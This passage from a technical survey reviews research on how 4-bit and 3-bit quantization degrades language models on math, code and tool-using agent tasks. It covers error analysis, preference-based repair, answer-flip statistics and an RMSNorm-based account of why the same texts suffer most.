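Conceptual errors are by far the most common in both columns, and their share did not fall. The shares of method and execution errors rose, offset by a drop in reasoning errors to almost none. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to earlier mistakes hiding later ones.

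The columns also cover different problems. The first includes problems that the 16-bit model could never solve. The second has only problems it could solve, so a failure there is more likely to come from a slip than from a lack of understanding. A fairer baseline would be the problems that a 16-bit model solves on one run and fails on another.

The error types are hard to tell apart. When judges classified one faulty inequality, two called it a conceptual error, two a method error and one an execution error.

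### Which difficulty levels suffer

MATH sorts its problems into five levels. Li and colleagues write that levels 1 and 2 change only marginally and that the damage grows with difficulty. What they tabulate, however, is each level's share of a model's errors, which is not the same as its loss of accuracy. Combining those shares with the overall scores gives approximate numbers of wrong answers on the 5,000 test problems:

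| Model | Level 1, 16-bit | Level 1, AWQ | Level 5, 16-bit | Level 5, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 217 | 346 | 1,195 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 50 | 537 | 605 |

The 7B model fits that description, with half of the errors that quantization added falling at level 5. The 0.5B model instead gained more errors on the easiest problems than on the hardest, presumably because it was already failing nearly all of the hardest ones. Quantization seems to do the most harm on problems near the limit of a model's ability, which for a very small model are easy problems.

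### Repair with 332 examples

Li and colleagues used the faulty steps to build training data. They cut each wrong solution off at its first error and had a much larger model continue from there to the correct answer. Each training example pairs this corrected solution, *y*⁺, with the quantized model's own wrong one, *y*⁻. They then trained with direct preference optimization, which maximizes the average of

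$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the problem, π_θ the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy from before training, β a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The objective rises when the model makes the corrected solution more probable, and the wrong one less probable, than the frozen copy does. As few as 332 examples were enough, and training took three to five minutes on one graphics card. Training adjusted small added matrices and left the 4-bit weights unchanged.

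These are the scores on MATH-500, in percent, before and after the repair:

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.0 | 13.8 → 15.2 | 15.4 → 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4 | 29.6 → 36.8 | 26.4 → 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 33.2 → 34.6 | 33.6 → 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.6 | 8.2 → 9.4 | 8.6 → 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.2 | 21.0 → 26.4 | 21.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0 | 29.0 → 38.4 | 31.2 → 40.6 |
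| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 42.4 → 45.6 | 41.6 → 46.0 |

On average, the repair brought both kinds of 4-bit model back to the 16-bit score, but it barely improved the 0.5B model, which had lost about half of its score. The 7B model gained 3 to 4 points although it had lost nothing, so some of the improvement may come from the extra mathematics training. Training the 16-bit models the same way would have shown how much.

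The 16-bit baseline is also surprisingly low. Before comparing models, Li and colleagues trained all of them to write solutions in a common step-by-step format. The 7B Qwen model then scored 41.6% on MATH-500, compared with 72.48% on the full MATH test in their first set of results. The two tests have a similar mix of topics and difficulty, so the format training, or some change in the testing, seems to have lowered the score by about 30 points. The repaired 4-bit model still scores far below the original 16-bit model.

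The strongest evidence that locating the first error helps is a comparison of training sets of equal size. Across the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two 3B models, average MATH-500 accuracy was 29.1% before repair. Training on the corrected continuations, which restart from the faulty step, raised it to 37.2%, while training on randomly chosen mathematics solutions raised it to 32.3%. Training on complete correct solutions to the failed problems lowered it to 23.7%.

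### Prompts, sampling penalties and further training

Lian and colleagues tried to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B without changing its weights. They added one of three instructions to the prompt and tested the GPTQ versions on 100 MBPP problems:

| Instruction | 4-bit accuracy | 4-bit tokens | 3-bit accuracy | 3-bit tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5,380 | 88% | 9,704 |
| Do not think | 90% | 4,496 | 83% | 7,494 |
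| Use few tokens | 87% | 5,211 | 77% | 6,710 |
| Do not restate earlier steps | 81% | 3,767 | 80% | 7,367 |

At 4 bits, telling the model not to think shortened its reasoning to below the BF16 length of 4,692 tokens without lowering accuracy. This result comes from only a few problems on one benchmark, so the instruction is worth trying but shouldn't be relied on. At 3 bits, every instruction lowered accuracy by at least 5 points.

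They also tested a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token already in the prompt or answer. Stronger penalties shortened the reasoning on AIME 2025 but often reduced accuracy. The penalty discourages needless repetition, but it also discourages reusing digits and variable names, which a mathematical solution has to do. The penalty on hesitation words avoids that problem.

Quantization-aware training did better than either, though the test was at 3 bits. Lian and colleagues used DiscQuant, which rounds weights based on how the rounding affects the whole model's output, whereas GPTQ works layer by layer. Their 3-bit Qwen3-4B reached 68% accuracy with an average of 9,500 reasoning tokens. The BF16 model scored 73% with 8,500 tokens, and the best GPTQ version, calibrated on reasoning text, scored 65% with 12,000.

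The training text also matters. A common method trains the quantized model to match the BF16 model's probabilities on a fixed set of solutions, an objective that Lv and colleagues also prefer. In use, however, the quantized model continues from its own text, which drifts further from those solutions as an answer gets longer. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Right On Q* that models trained on fixed solutions often fail to finish within a token limit that is ample for the original model. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the quantized model write its own solutions and training it to match the original model's probabilities on them.

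Zheng and colleagues used this approach to get the best average over nine benchmarks for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters at 2 and 3 bits. The gains were largest on tasks that need long reasoning. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* first trains on fixed text and then adds a few hundred steps of on-policy distillation, which contributes more of the recovery at lower bit widths. Neither result shows how much either kind of training would shorten the reasoning of a 4-bit model, where GPTQ and AWQ lengthen the reasoning much less.

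## Code generation and coding agents

Generated programs either pass their tests or fail them, so researchers can compare the original and quantized models task by task to find the tasks that only the original model solves. The overall score on a coding benchmark does not identify these tasks.

### Answer flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when someone compresses a model. Suppose a BF16 model solves 60 of 100 problems. After quantization, 8 of those 60 turn wrong and 7 of the other 40 turn right:

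| | 4-bit right | 4-bit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| BF16 wrong | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by 1 point, but 15 outcomes change, because the quantized model fails 8 problems it used to solve and solves 7 it used to fail. The 7 new solutions don't help a developer who needs one of the 8 lost ones.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published results for 1,707 combinations of a compressed model and a benchmark, with models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of items that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 cases where the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two models got different items right. Singh also compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one made with GPTQ and the other with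 AWQ. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on GSM8K but had different outcomes on 17.7% of the problems.

Item-level results also make a comparison more precise. If *b* of *n* problems turn wrong and *c* turn right, the change in accuracy has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

In the example this is 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 from the earlier formula for independent scores.

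McNemar's test uses only *b* and *c*. If quantization changed individual outcomes without favoring losses or gains, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 8 losses and 7 gains would be unremarkable. The corresponding odds ratio is *b*/*c*, here 8/7 = 1.14. A ratio of 1 means that losses and gains balance, and a ratio of 3 means three lost solutions for every new one.

### Six 4-bit methods on Python and Java

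*Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) applied this test to two 7-billion-parameter code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and the older CodeLlama. It compared each 16-bit model with six 4-bit versions. Four used one each of GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 (through the BitsAndBytes library) and the GGUF format Q4_K_M. The other two used AQLM and QuIP#, which rely on codebooks, or tables of allowed values for several weights at once. AQLM learns its codebooks from sample text, while QuIP# uses a fixed codebook after applying a random rotation that spreads outliers over many weights.

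The models wrote one program per task, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks, many of which require several libraries. CoderEval's tasks come from open-source projects, and Afrin and colleagues used 190 Python tasks and 184 Java tasks.

| Version | Qwen, BigCodeBench | Qwen, CoderEval Python | Qwen, CoderEval Java | CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | CodeLlama, CoderEval Python | CodeLlama, CoderEval Java |
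|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 41 | 27 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| AWQ | 41 | 28 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| GPTQ | 41 | 23 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 30 |
| Q4_K_M | 40 | 26 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| NF4 | 39 | 27 | 26 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| AQLM | 41 | 31 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 33 |
| QuIP# | 32 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 28 |

Most versions stay within a few points of the 16-bit model. On BigCodeBench, four differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The published odds ratios and failure rates imply roughly these counts:

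| Version | Solutions lost | Solutions gained | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, QuIP# | 174 | 64 | 2.71 |
| CodeLlama, QuIP# | 155 | 30 | 5.10 |
| CodeLlama, NF4 | 105 | 51 | 2.05 |
| CodeLlama, AQLM | 91 | 147 | 0.62 |

The paper's conclusion names only QuIP# as causing significant losses, but NF4 also caused significant losses in CodeLlama. The odds ratio measures how many solutions a model lost for each one it gained, not how many it lost in total. CodeLlama with QuIP# lost nearly twice as many solutions per gain as Qwen did, although Qwen lost more in total.

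The largest odds ratio in the study, 19, comes from a much smaller test of 53 Java tasks from the McEval benchmark. CodeLlama's pass rate on these tasks fell from 25% to 8% when it was quantized with QuIP#, a net loss of nine tasks. Nine losses and no gains would give a ratio of 19 if half a task were added to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

Versions that stayed near the baseline still had many flips. Qwen with AWQ scored 41% on BigCodeBench, as before, but failed about 58 tasks that the 16-bit model had solved and must have solved about as many new ones. At that rate, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a loss of 1 point would go unnoticed. Singh gives the number of items needed to show that two models are equivalent to within a margin *m*, if a share *d* of the items flip and the true difference is zero:

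$$n = d\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2$$

If 10% of outcomes switch between pass and fail, a test with a 2-point margin requires about 1,550 tasks. BigCodeBench is fairly close to that size, but finding no significant loss on CoderEval or McEval is weak evidence that none occurred.

Afrin and colleagues did not test why QuIP# did so badly. They downloaded ready-made GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and GGUF models, but made the QuIP# and AQLM versions themselves, using Wikipedia text for calibration. The Wikipedia text cannot be the whole explanation, since AQLM used it too and often had the best score. QuIP# also used the least memory, so it may have kept less information about the weights. The particular QuIP# models they made may also have been faulty, which only a second set could rule out.

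The input mattered more for CodeLlama than for Qwen. Under five of the six quantization methods, CodeLlama was more likely to fail tasks it had solved at 16 bits when their prompts were longer and more varied. The strongest correlation, for QuIP#, was about 0.32, so prompt variety accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in failures. Qwen showed almost no such pattern, and with GPTQ it failed slightly more often on simpler prompts.

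Afrin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's larger and more varied training data left it with more redundancy. This is hard to reconcile with the scaling formulas of Kumar and colleagues and of Ouyang and colleagues, in which quantization does more damage to models trained on more text. The two code models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

A quantized model may also write a different program that still works. In one task, the program had to check whether a class implements an interface. The 16-bit Qwen model wrote an 18-line routine. Five of the 4-bit versions solved the task in five or six lines. The QuIP# version failed because its two-line expression didn't check for the required methods.

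An automated code checker found no new security problems in any of the 4-bit versions' programs. It also found that all six 4-bit Qwen versions wrote 38% to 64% more lines than the 16-bit model on CoderEval's Python tasks. Six different methods are unlikely to all cause a similarly large increase, especially since the programs for BigCodeBench stayed about the same length. The 16-bit model may have been run differently on CoderEval.

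### How much flips without quantization

The same doubt about the baseline affects *The Illusion of Equivalency*, which compares individual answers from four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its measure, correctness agreement, is the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. The best agreement across all the tests was 68.2%, from which the paper infers that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But the remaining 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. If *A*₀ and *A*_q are the two accuracies and *C* is the agreement, the share that flips is

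$$\text{flips} = A_0 + A_q - 2C$$

For that case, Mistral-7B at 6 bits on the science questions of ARC, it gives 80.8 + 71.0 − 136.4 = 15.4%. The same formula gives these flip rates at 8 and 4 bits:

| Model | ARC, 8-bit | ARC, 4-bit (Q4_K) | HellaSwag, 8-bit | HellaSwag, 4-bit (Q4_K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.3% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.3% | 28.3% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
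| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 21.8% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Rounding should flip far fewer answers at 8 bits than at 4 bits, because the 8-bit grid is about 17 times finer. The flip rates are nearly equal, so most of these flips probably have another cause. Perplexity is also similar at 8 and 4 bits. For Llama-3.2-3B on Wikipedia text, it rose from 8.16 to 10.23 at 8 bits and to 10.50 at 4 bits. The original models probably ran with different software or settings from the quantized ones.

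Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such effects separately. They used Cloudflare's Clef models, which have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters and choose one option from a fixed list. They counted how many of 2,400 choices changed, including changes from one wrong option to another.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a BF16 server | 0 | 0 or 4 |
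| Running BF16 on different software | 6 or 8 | 13 or 16 |
| Handling questions in batches of eight instead of singly | 8 | 15 |
| Using a different routine for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit weights (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |

The first four changes keep the same weights but alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the tiny rounding errors in each sum. They flipped at most 0.7% of the choices, compared with 5.8% and 3.5% for 4-bit weights. Restarting models in NVFP4, with 4-bit activations as well, flipped up to 0.9%, the most of any disturbance that left the weights unchanged.

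On a larger set of 31,275 questions, quantizing the 27B model to Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers but reduced the number of correct ones by only six. Of the changed answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. For the 9B model, 527 went from right to wrong and 413 from wrong to right.

As with the hesitation words in long reasoning, most flips happen where the original model was nearly undecided. If *m* is the original's margin between its two best options and quantization adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

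$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time and a margin of two σ only 2%. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this account on reward models, which score answers for use in training. At least 89% of the flips fell within two σ in each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method.

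The formula worked less well for chat models judging which of two answers was better. 4-bit RTN changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's judgements, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, so its accuracy hardly moved. It changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's judgements, well above the 23.6% the formula predicted. Many of these had margins of three to five σ, so quantization can reverse a small model's judgement even when the margin is fairly large.

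Small differences are more likely to matter in longer outputs. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use. Servers normally save time by reusing stored results for the part of a conversation they have already processed. Turning this reuse on changed the output in 37.4% of the 16-bit runs and 82.5% of the Q4_K_M runs, although in principle it should make no difference. With reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly.

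A control run used the 4-bit weights but did the arithmetic with the 16-bit routines. Its outputs diverged about as often as the 16-bit model's, so the extra instability seems to come mainly from llama.cpp's routines for quantized models, not from the rounded weights.

Even a change to a question that leaves the correct answer the same can alter many of a very small model's answers. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed the answer in 42% of comparisons for the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B and 28% for Qwen3-1.7B. 4-bit RTN raised these rates to 64% and 34%. The 4-bit 0.6B model often chose the same letter regardless of what the option said. Averaging its probabilities over four option orders raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%, close to the 49.4% the 16-bit model scored with a single order.

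### Agents that run and revise their code

A coding agent can run a program, read the error and try again, so it may recover from mistakes that would sink a single attempt. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with OJBench, a set of programming-competition problems. The agent could call a Python tool up to about five times before submitting its answer. The problems were hard for these models, and none of them solved any in the hardest category. The remaining 115 problems, each attempted three times, gave these success rates in percent:

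| Model | Parameters | BF16 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | 13.9 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Devstral-Small | 24B | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

None of the changes is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but all six Qwen scores fell, with 68 solutions lost and 29 gained in total. These counts are not independent, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions share a BF16 baseline and each problem appears three times. They still suggest a small real loss, but the benchmark is too hard and too short to measure it for any one model.

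The 7B Qwen model, the only small one here, relied more on running code after quantization. In BF16 it succeeded in 27 of the 345 attempts, 17 of them without running code. The AWQ version succeeded in 25, all after running code, and the GPTQ version in 23, 20 of them after running code. The AWQ version also solved eight of the problems that the BF16 model had solved without code, but it ran code for all eight. The AWQ version's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it would do without the tool, or to how much extra computing each solution takes.

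The 14B Qwen model changed less. It succeeded in 39 attempts in BF16, 21 of them without the tool. The AWQ version succeeded in 32 and the GPTQ version in 34, with 17 of them in each case without the tool.

Mistral's Devstral-Small tried to call its tool on 42.0% of attempts in BF16, but on only 27.0% with AWQ and 21.4% with GPTQ. The drop didn't hurt its score, probably because most of its calls were malformed and never ran. Even in BF16, it made a valid call on only 8.7% of attempts. In a system that accepted its call format, making fewer calls might have led to fewer solutions.

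Its failures also shifted from crashes towards wrong answers. Per run of 115 problems, crashes fell from 53 to 37 with AWQ and 39 with GPTQ, while wrong answers rose from 45 to 51 with AWQ and 52 with GPTQ. Users can miss a wrong answer more easily than a crash.

### Failed tool calls behind a steady score

A benchmark can also hide damage by tolerating errors. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, studied customer-service agents, which call tools but do not write programs. In the telecom tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated customer to use the tools on the customer's phone, because only the customer can use them. The benchmark counts a call to any tool outside the agent's list as an error, and it ends the conversation after ten failed calls.

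All six models have more than 8 billion parameters. The "active" figure for two of them is the number of parameters they use for each token. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the percentage of the agent's calls that named a tool not on its list.

| Model | Parameters | Score, BF16 | Score, 4-bit | Invalid tools, BF16 | Invalid tools, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
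| Gemma-4 | 26B, 4B active | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 35B, 3B active | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Quantizing the 31B Gemma model raised its invalid tool calls from 649 to 1,646 over 456 conversations but lowered its score by only 1.3 points. Nearly all of these calls named real tools on the customer's phone, such as one that checks whether the phone can send picture messages. The BF16 model had already made this mistake with almost all of the same tools, so quantization mostly made it more frequent.

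The ten-error allowance gave the agent time to recover. Jang and colleagues rescored the recorded conversations under stricter limits, counting a task as solved only if the agent had stayed within the limit. The gap between the BF16 and 4-bit scores grew to 7.5 points with five errors allowed and 16.7 points with two. These figures are projections, since they did not rerun the agents. Even with ten errors allowed, the original test ended 46 conversations at 4 bits for reaching the limit, compared with 5 in BF16. In one of the 46, the 4-bit agent correctly found that the phone was on a slow network and had the customer switch it. It then kept calling the customer's tools itself until it reached ten errors and scored zero.

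A high error rate in BF16 did not always lead to a large increase after quantization. The 26B Gemma model started at almost the same rate as the 31B but rose by only 3.8 points, which could be chance. Among the Qwen models, only the 27B Qwen-3.5 had a significant rise, and its invalid calls remained rare.

When the software checked each call before running it and returned invalid ones to the agent for correction, the 4-bit Gemma model's invalid calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and its score rose from 65.4% to 71.3%. The same check raised the BF16 model's score to 68.9% and made no significant difference to the Qwen models, which had few invalid calls to correct.

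## Why the same texts cause large errors under every quantization method

Two 4-bit copies of the same model can solve different problems, as the GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B did on GSM8K. But when errors are averaged over longer passages, different methods cause their largest errors on mostly the same passages.

Chang and colleagues measured this on the first 512 tokens of 10,000 English web documents from the FineWeb collection. They compared 3-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3-70B. The methods were GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 with its 3-bit counterpart NF3, and EfficientQAT, a light form of quantization-aware training.

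For each pair of copies of the same model, Chang and colleagues computed the correlation between the two sets of quantization errors. A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.82 across the 50 pairs. They also compared the 10% of documents with the largest errors under each method, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

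| Model | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, 4-bit pairs | Jaccard similarity of the worst tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The average Jaccard similarity was 0.51, which corresponds to about 675 shared documents out of 1,000. Two random tenths would share about 100, a similarity of 0.05. Llama-3-8B has the highest correlations but only moderate overlap, perhaps because a few documents with extreme errors raise its correlations.

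Calibration mismatch can add to the damage, but it cannot be the main reason the same texts have large errors under GPTQ, AWQ and NF4. GPTQ used calibration data from C4 and AWQ used data from the Pile, while NF4 needs none. Yet on Llama-3-8B, NF4's errors correlated at 0.95 with those of both 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ.

The worst documents also have no obvious subject in common. For the two larger models, they covered all 24 of an automatic classifier's topics, and no topic accounted for more than 12% of the documents. The quantized copies all come from the same original model, so Chang and colleagues looked for the cause there.

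### How RMSNorm can make small activations large

A layer adds its results to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list. This running total is called the residual stream. If *z*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the total that enters layer *l*, attention and the MLP update it in turn:

$$r^{(l)} = z^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad z^{(l)} = r^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r^{(l)})\big)$$

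RMSNorm rescales the numbers before each operation. It divides them by their root-mean-square value and multiplies each channel by a learned factor γ:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \frac{r}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of channels and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. All the methods in the comparison leave γ at 16 bits.

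Without γ, every token would come out of RMSNorm with the same overall size, but γ differs greatly between channels. The residual stream has a few channels with very large values, and γ is often smallest for the largest of them. In one middle layer of Llama-3-70B, the median γ is 0.176, while the strongest outlier channel has a γ of 0.010. An outlier raises the root-mean-square value, so dividing by it shrinks all the other channels, and γ then shrinks the outlier too.

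A case with four channels and γ = (0.1, 1, 1, 1) shows the effect:

| | Strong outlier | Weak outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Residual values | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| Length of the list before RMSNorm | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Root-mean-square value | 5.07 | 1.32 |
| Values after RMSNorm | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) |
| Length of the list after RMSNorm | 0.39 | 1.32 |

The token with the smaller residual ends up with the larger values. If the next matrix has an error of 0.02 in each of the three weights that multiply the ordinary channels, its output is off by 0.012 for the token with the strong outlier and by 0.045 for the token with the weak outlier.

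### The proposed chain from weak outliers to large errors

Chang and colleagues think that this reversal causes the large errors. To examine it, they took 1,000 documents with the largest errors under 3-bit AWQ and compared them with 1,000 from the half with the smallest errors. They propose the following chain, based on activations in the upper layers of the unquantized models:

1. The large-error documents have fewer or weaker outliers. The evidence is their lower kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized values, which rises sharply when a few values are extreme.
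2. Their residual streams are therefore smaller.
3. After RMSNorm, their values are larger than those of the other documents.
4. Larger values entering the MLP amplify the rounding errors in its weights. The size of the input correlated at more than 0.6 with the squared error of the MLP's output in most upper layers.
5. Each layer adds its error to the residual stream, where the later layers pick it up, so the errors accumulate.

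Across all 10,000 documents, the size of the residual in the last layer correlated negatively with the final quantization error. At 3 bits, the correlation averaged over methods was −0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.76 for Llama-3-8B, −0.78 for Mistral-Nemo and −0.80 for Llama-3-70B. A correlation of −0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in the errors. The correlations were also negative in the last few layers of the 4-bit copies.

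The formula for RMSNorm explains how a smaller residual can produce larger values, but the evidence for the steps from outliers to errors consists of correlations and comparisons between groups of documents. Chang and colleagues did not strengthen or weaken the outliers to see whether the error changed. Some other property of the documents, such as how well the original model predicts them, might affect both the outliers and the error. Before quantization, Llama-3-8B predicted the large-error documents better than the collection as a whole, with a perplexity of 5.62 compared with 9.57.

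A small residual could also do harm by another route. Suppose that earlier layers have already left an error δ in the residual stream. The next RMSNorm passes on roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} \odot \gamma$$

so the same δ becomes a larger error when the residual is small, even if the weights of the next layer are perfect. The correlations cannot separate this route from the amplification of fresh rounding errors, but experiments that change the model can help.

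### Replacing noisy activations with clean ones

Chang and colleagues used an experiment called activation patching. They ran a document through the 16-bit model and saved its activations, then ran the same document through the quantized model, replacing selected activations with the saved ones. If the predictions improved, errors in the replaced activations had been making them worse.

The MLP's three matrices transform its input *h* as follows:

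$$g = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,h), \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\,h, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,(g \odot u)$$

The function φ pushes most negative numbers close to zero, so each gate value in *g* determines how much of the matching value in *u* gets through. The next table gives the perplexity of the two smaller models on the large-error documents at 3 bits. Each of the last four columns shows the result of patching one kind of activation throughout the upper half of the layers.

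| Model and method | 16-bit | 3-bit | Attention output | *u* | Gate values *g* | Whole MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 9.42 | 12.26 | 11.12 | 12.64 | 10.20 | 9.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF3 | 9.42 | 12.53 | 11.35 | 12.97 | 10.61 | 9.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, AWQ | 5.62 | 10.68 | 9.27 | 9.97 | 6.42 | 5.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, NF3 | 5.62 | 11.02 | 9.49 | 10.48 | 6.43 | 5.92 |

Patching in clean gate values closed 62% to 85% of the gap to the 16-bit model. Clean values of *u* helped Llama a little and made Qwen worse. Patching attention closed nearly 40% of the gap for Qwen, although Chang and colleagues call its effect marginal.

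A wrong gate value could come from errors in the gate's weights or in its inputs. The researchers tested the two separately in the NF3 copy of Llama-3-8B. Restoring all the gate weights to 16 bits lowered the perplexity only from 11.02 to 10.45, while keeping those weights quantized and giving them clean inputs lowered it to 6.53. Most of the harm therefore comes from the error δ inherited from earlier operations rather than from fresh rounding errors in the gates, which fits the idea of accumulation.

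Patching at many layers repeatedly gives the quantized model information from an error-free run. The result shows that accurate gate inputs are enough to restore most of the prediction, but not where the errors began. Chang and colleagues also report patching results only for the large-error documents, so the experiment does not explain why the errors on other documents are smaller.

Another test of the late layers used early exiting, which applies the model's final RMSNorm and output matrix to an intermediate residual to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In the 40-layer Mistral-Nemo, predictions on the large-error documents stayed poor until about layer 36 and then improved sharply. The 3-bit copy began to diverge from the original at layer 33.

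This doesn't seem to mean that the late layers need more precise weights than the others. Keeping the last seven layers at 16 bits lowered the perplexity from 8.67 to 8.05, while the original model scored 5.60. That closed about a fifth of the gap, which is roughly proportional to those layers' 18% share of the total.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, found that damage was similarly spread across layers in nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with RTN, using one scale per row, and measured accuracy on 22 tasks. They then raised each layer to 8 bits in turn, ranked the layers by how much accuracy this recovered, and restored them in that order. On average, they had to restore about half the layers to recover 75% of the lost accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, however, restoring the three top-ranked layers recovered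 nearly all of it.

In all eight models where groups of 128 were possible, switching to these smaller groups recovered more of the lost accuracy than using the same memory on the most useful whole layers. The smaller groups recovered 33% to 79% of the loss, compared with 3% to 55% for the layers. These figures are averages over tasks, however, and a repair that raises the average may not help the worst texts most.

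### Did rare text really suffer less?

Chang and colleagues found that quantization caused larger errors on web documents to which the original Llama-3-70B gave a low negative log-likelihood (NLL). Earlier research on compression had found that unusual examples often lose the most. Documents with an NLL of at most 1 had an average quantization error of 0.67 under 3-bit AWQ and 1.00 under 3-bit GPTQ. For documents with an NLL of at least 4, which is a perplexity of 55 or more, the averages were 0.14 and 0.30.

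The perplexities for the whole collection imply an average error of 0.16 under AWQ and 0.30 under GPTQ. The error on rare text was therefore about the same as on the average document, while the error on highly predictable text was far larger.

A document with an NLL of 4 is far below the 11.8 that a model would get by guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, so rare text still has plenty of room to get worse. A strict ceiling effect is therefore not the reason.

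Random noise in the model's output would not produce this pattern either. Before turning its scores into probabilities, the model has one score per possible next token. If quantization added small independent errors with variance *v* to these scores, the expected NLL would rise by about

$$\frac{v}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

where *p*ₖ is the original probability of token *k*. The bracket is near 0 when the model is almost certain and near 1 when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Equal noise would therefore usually hurt rare text more.

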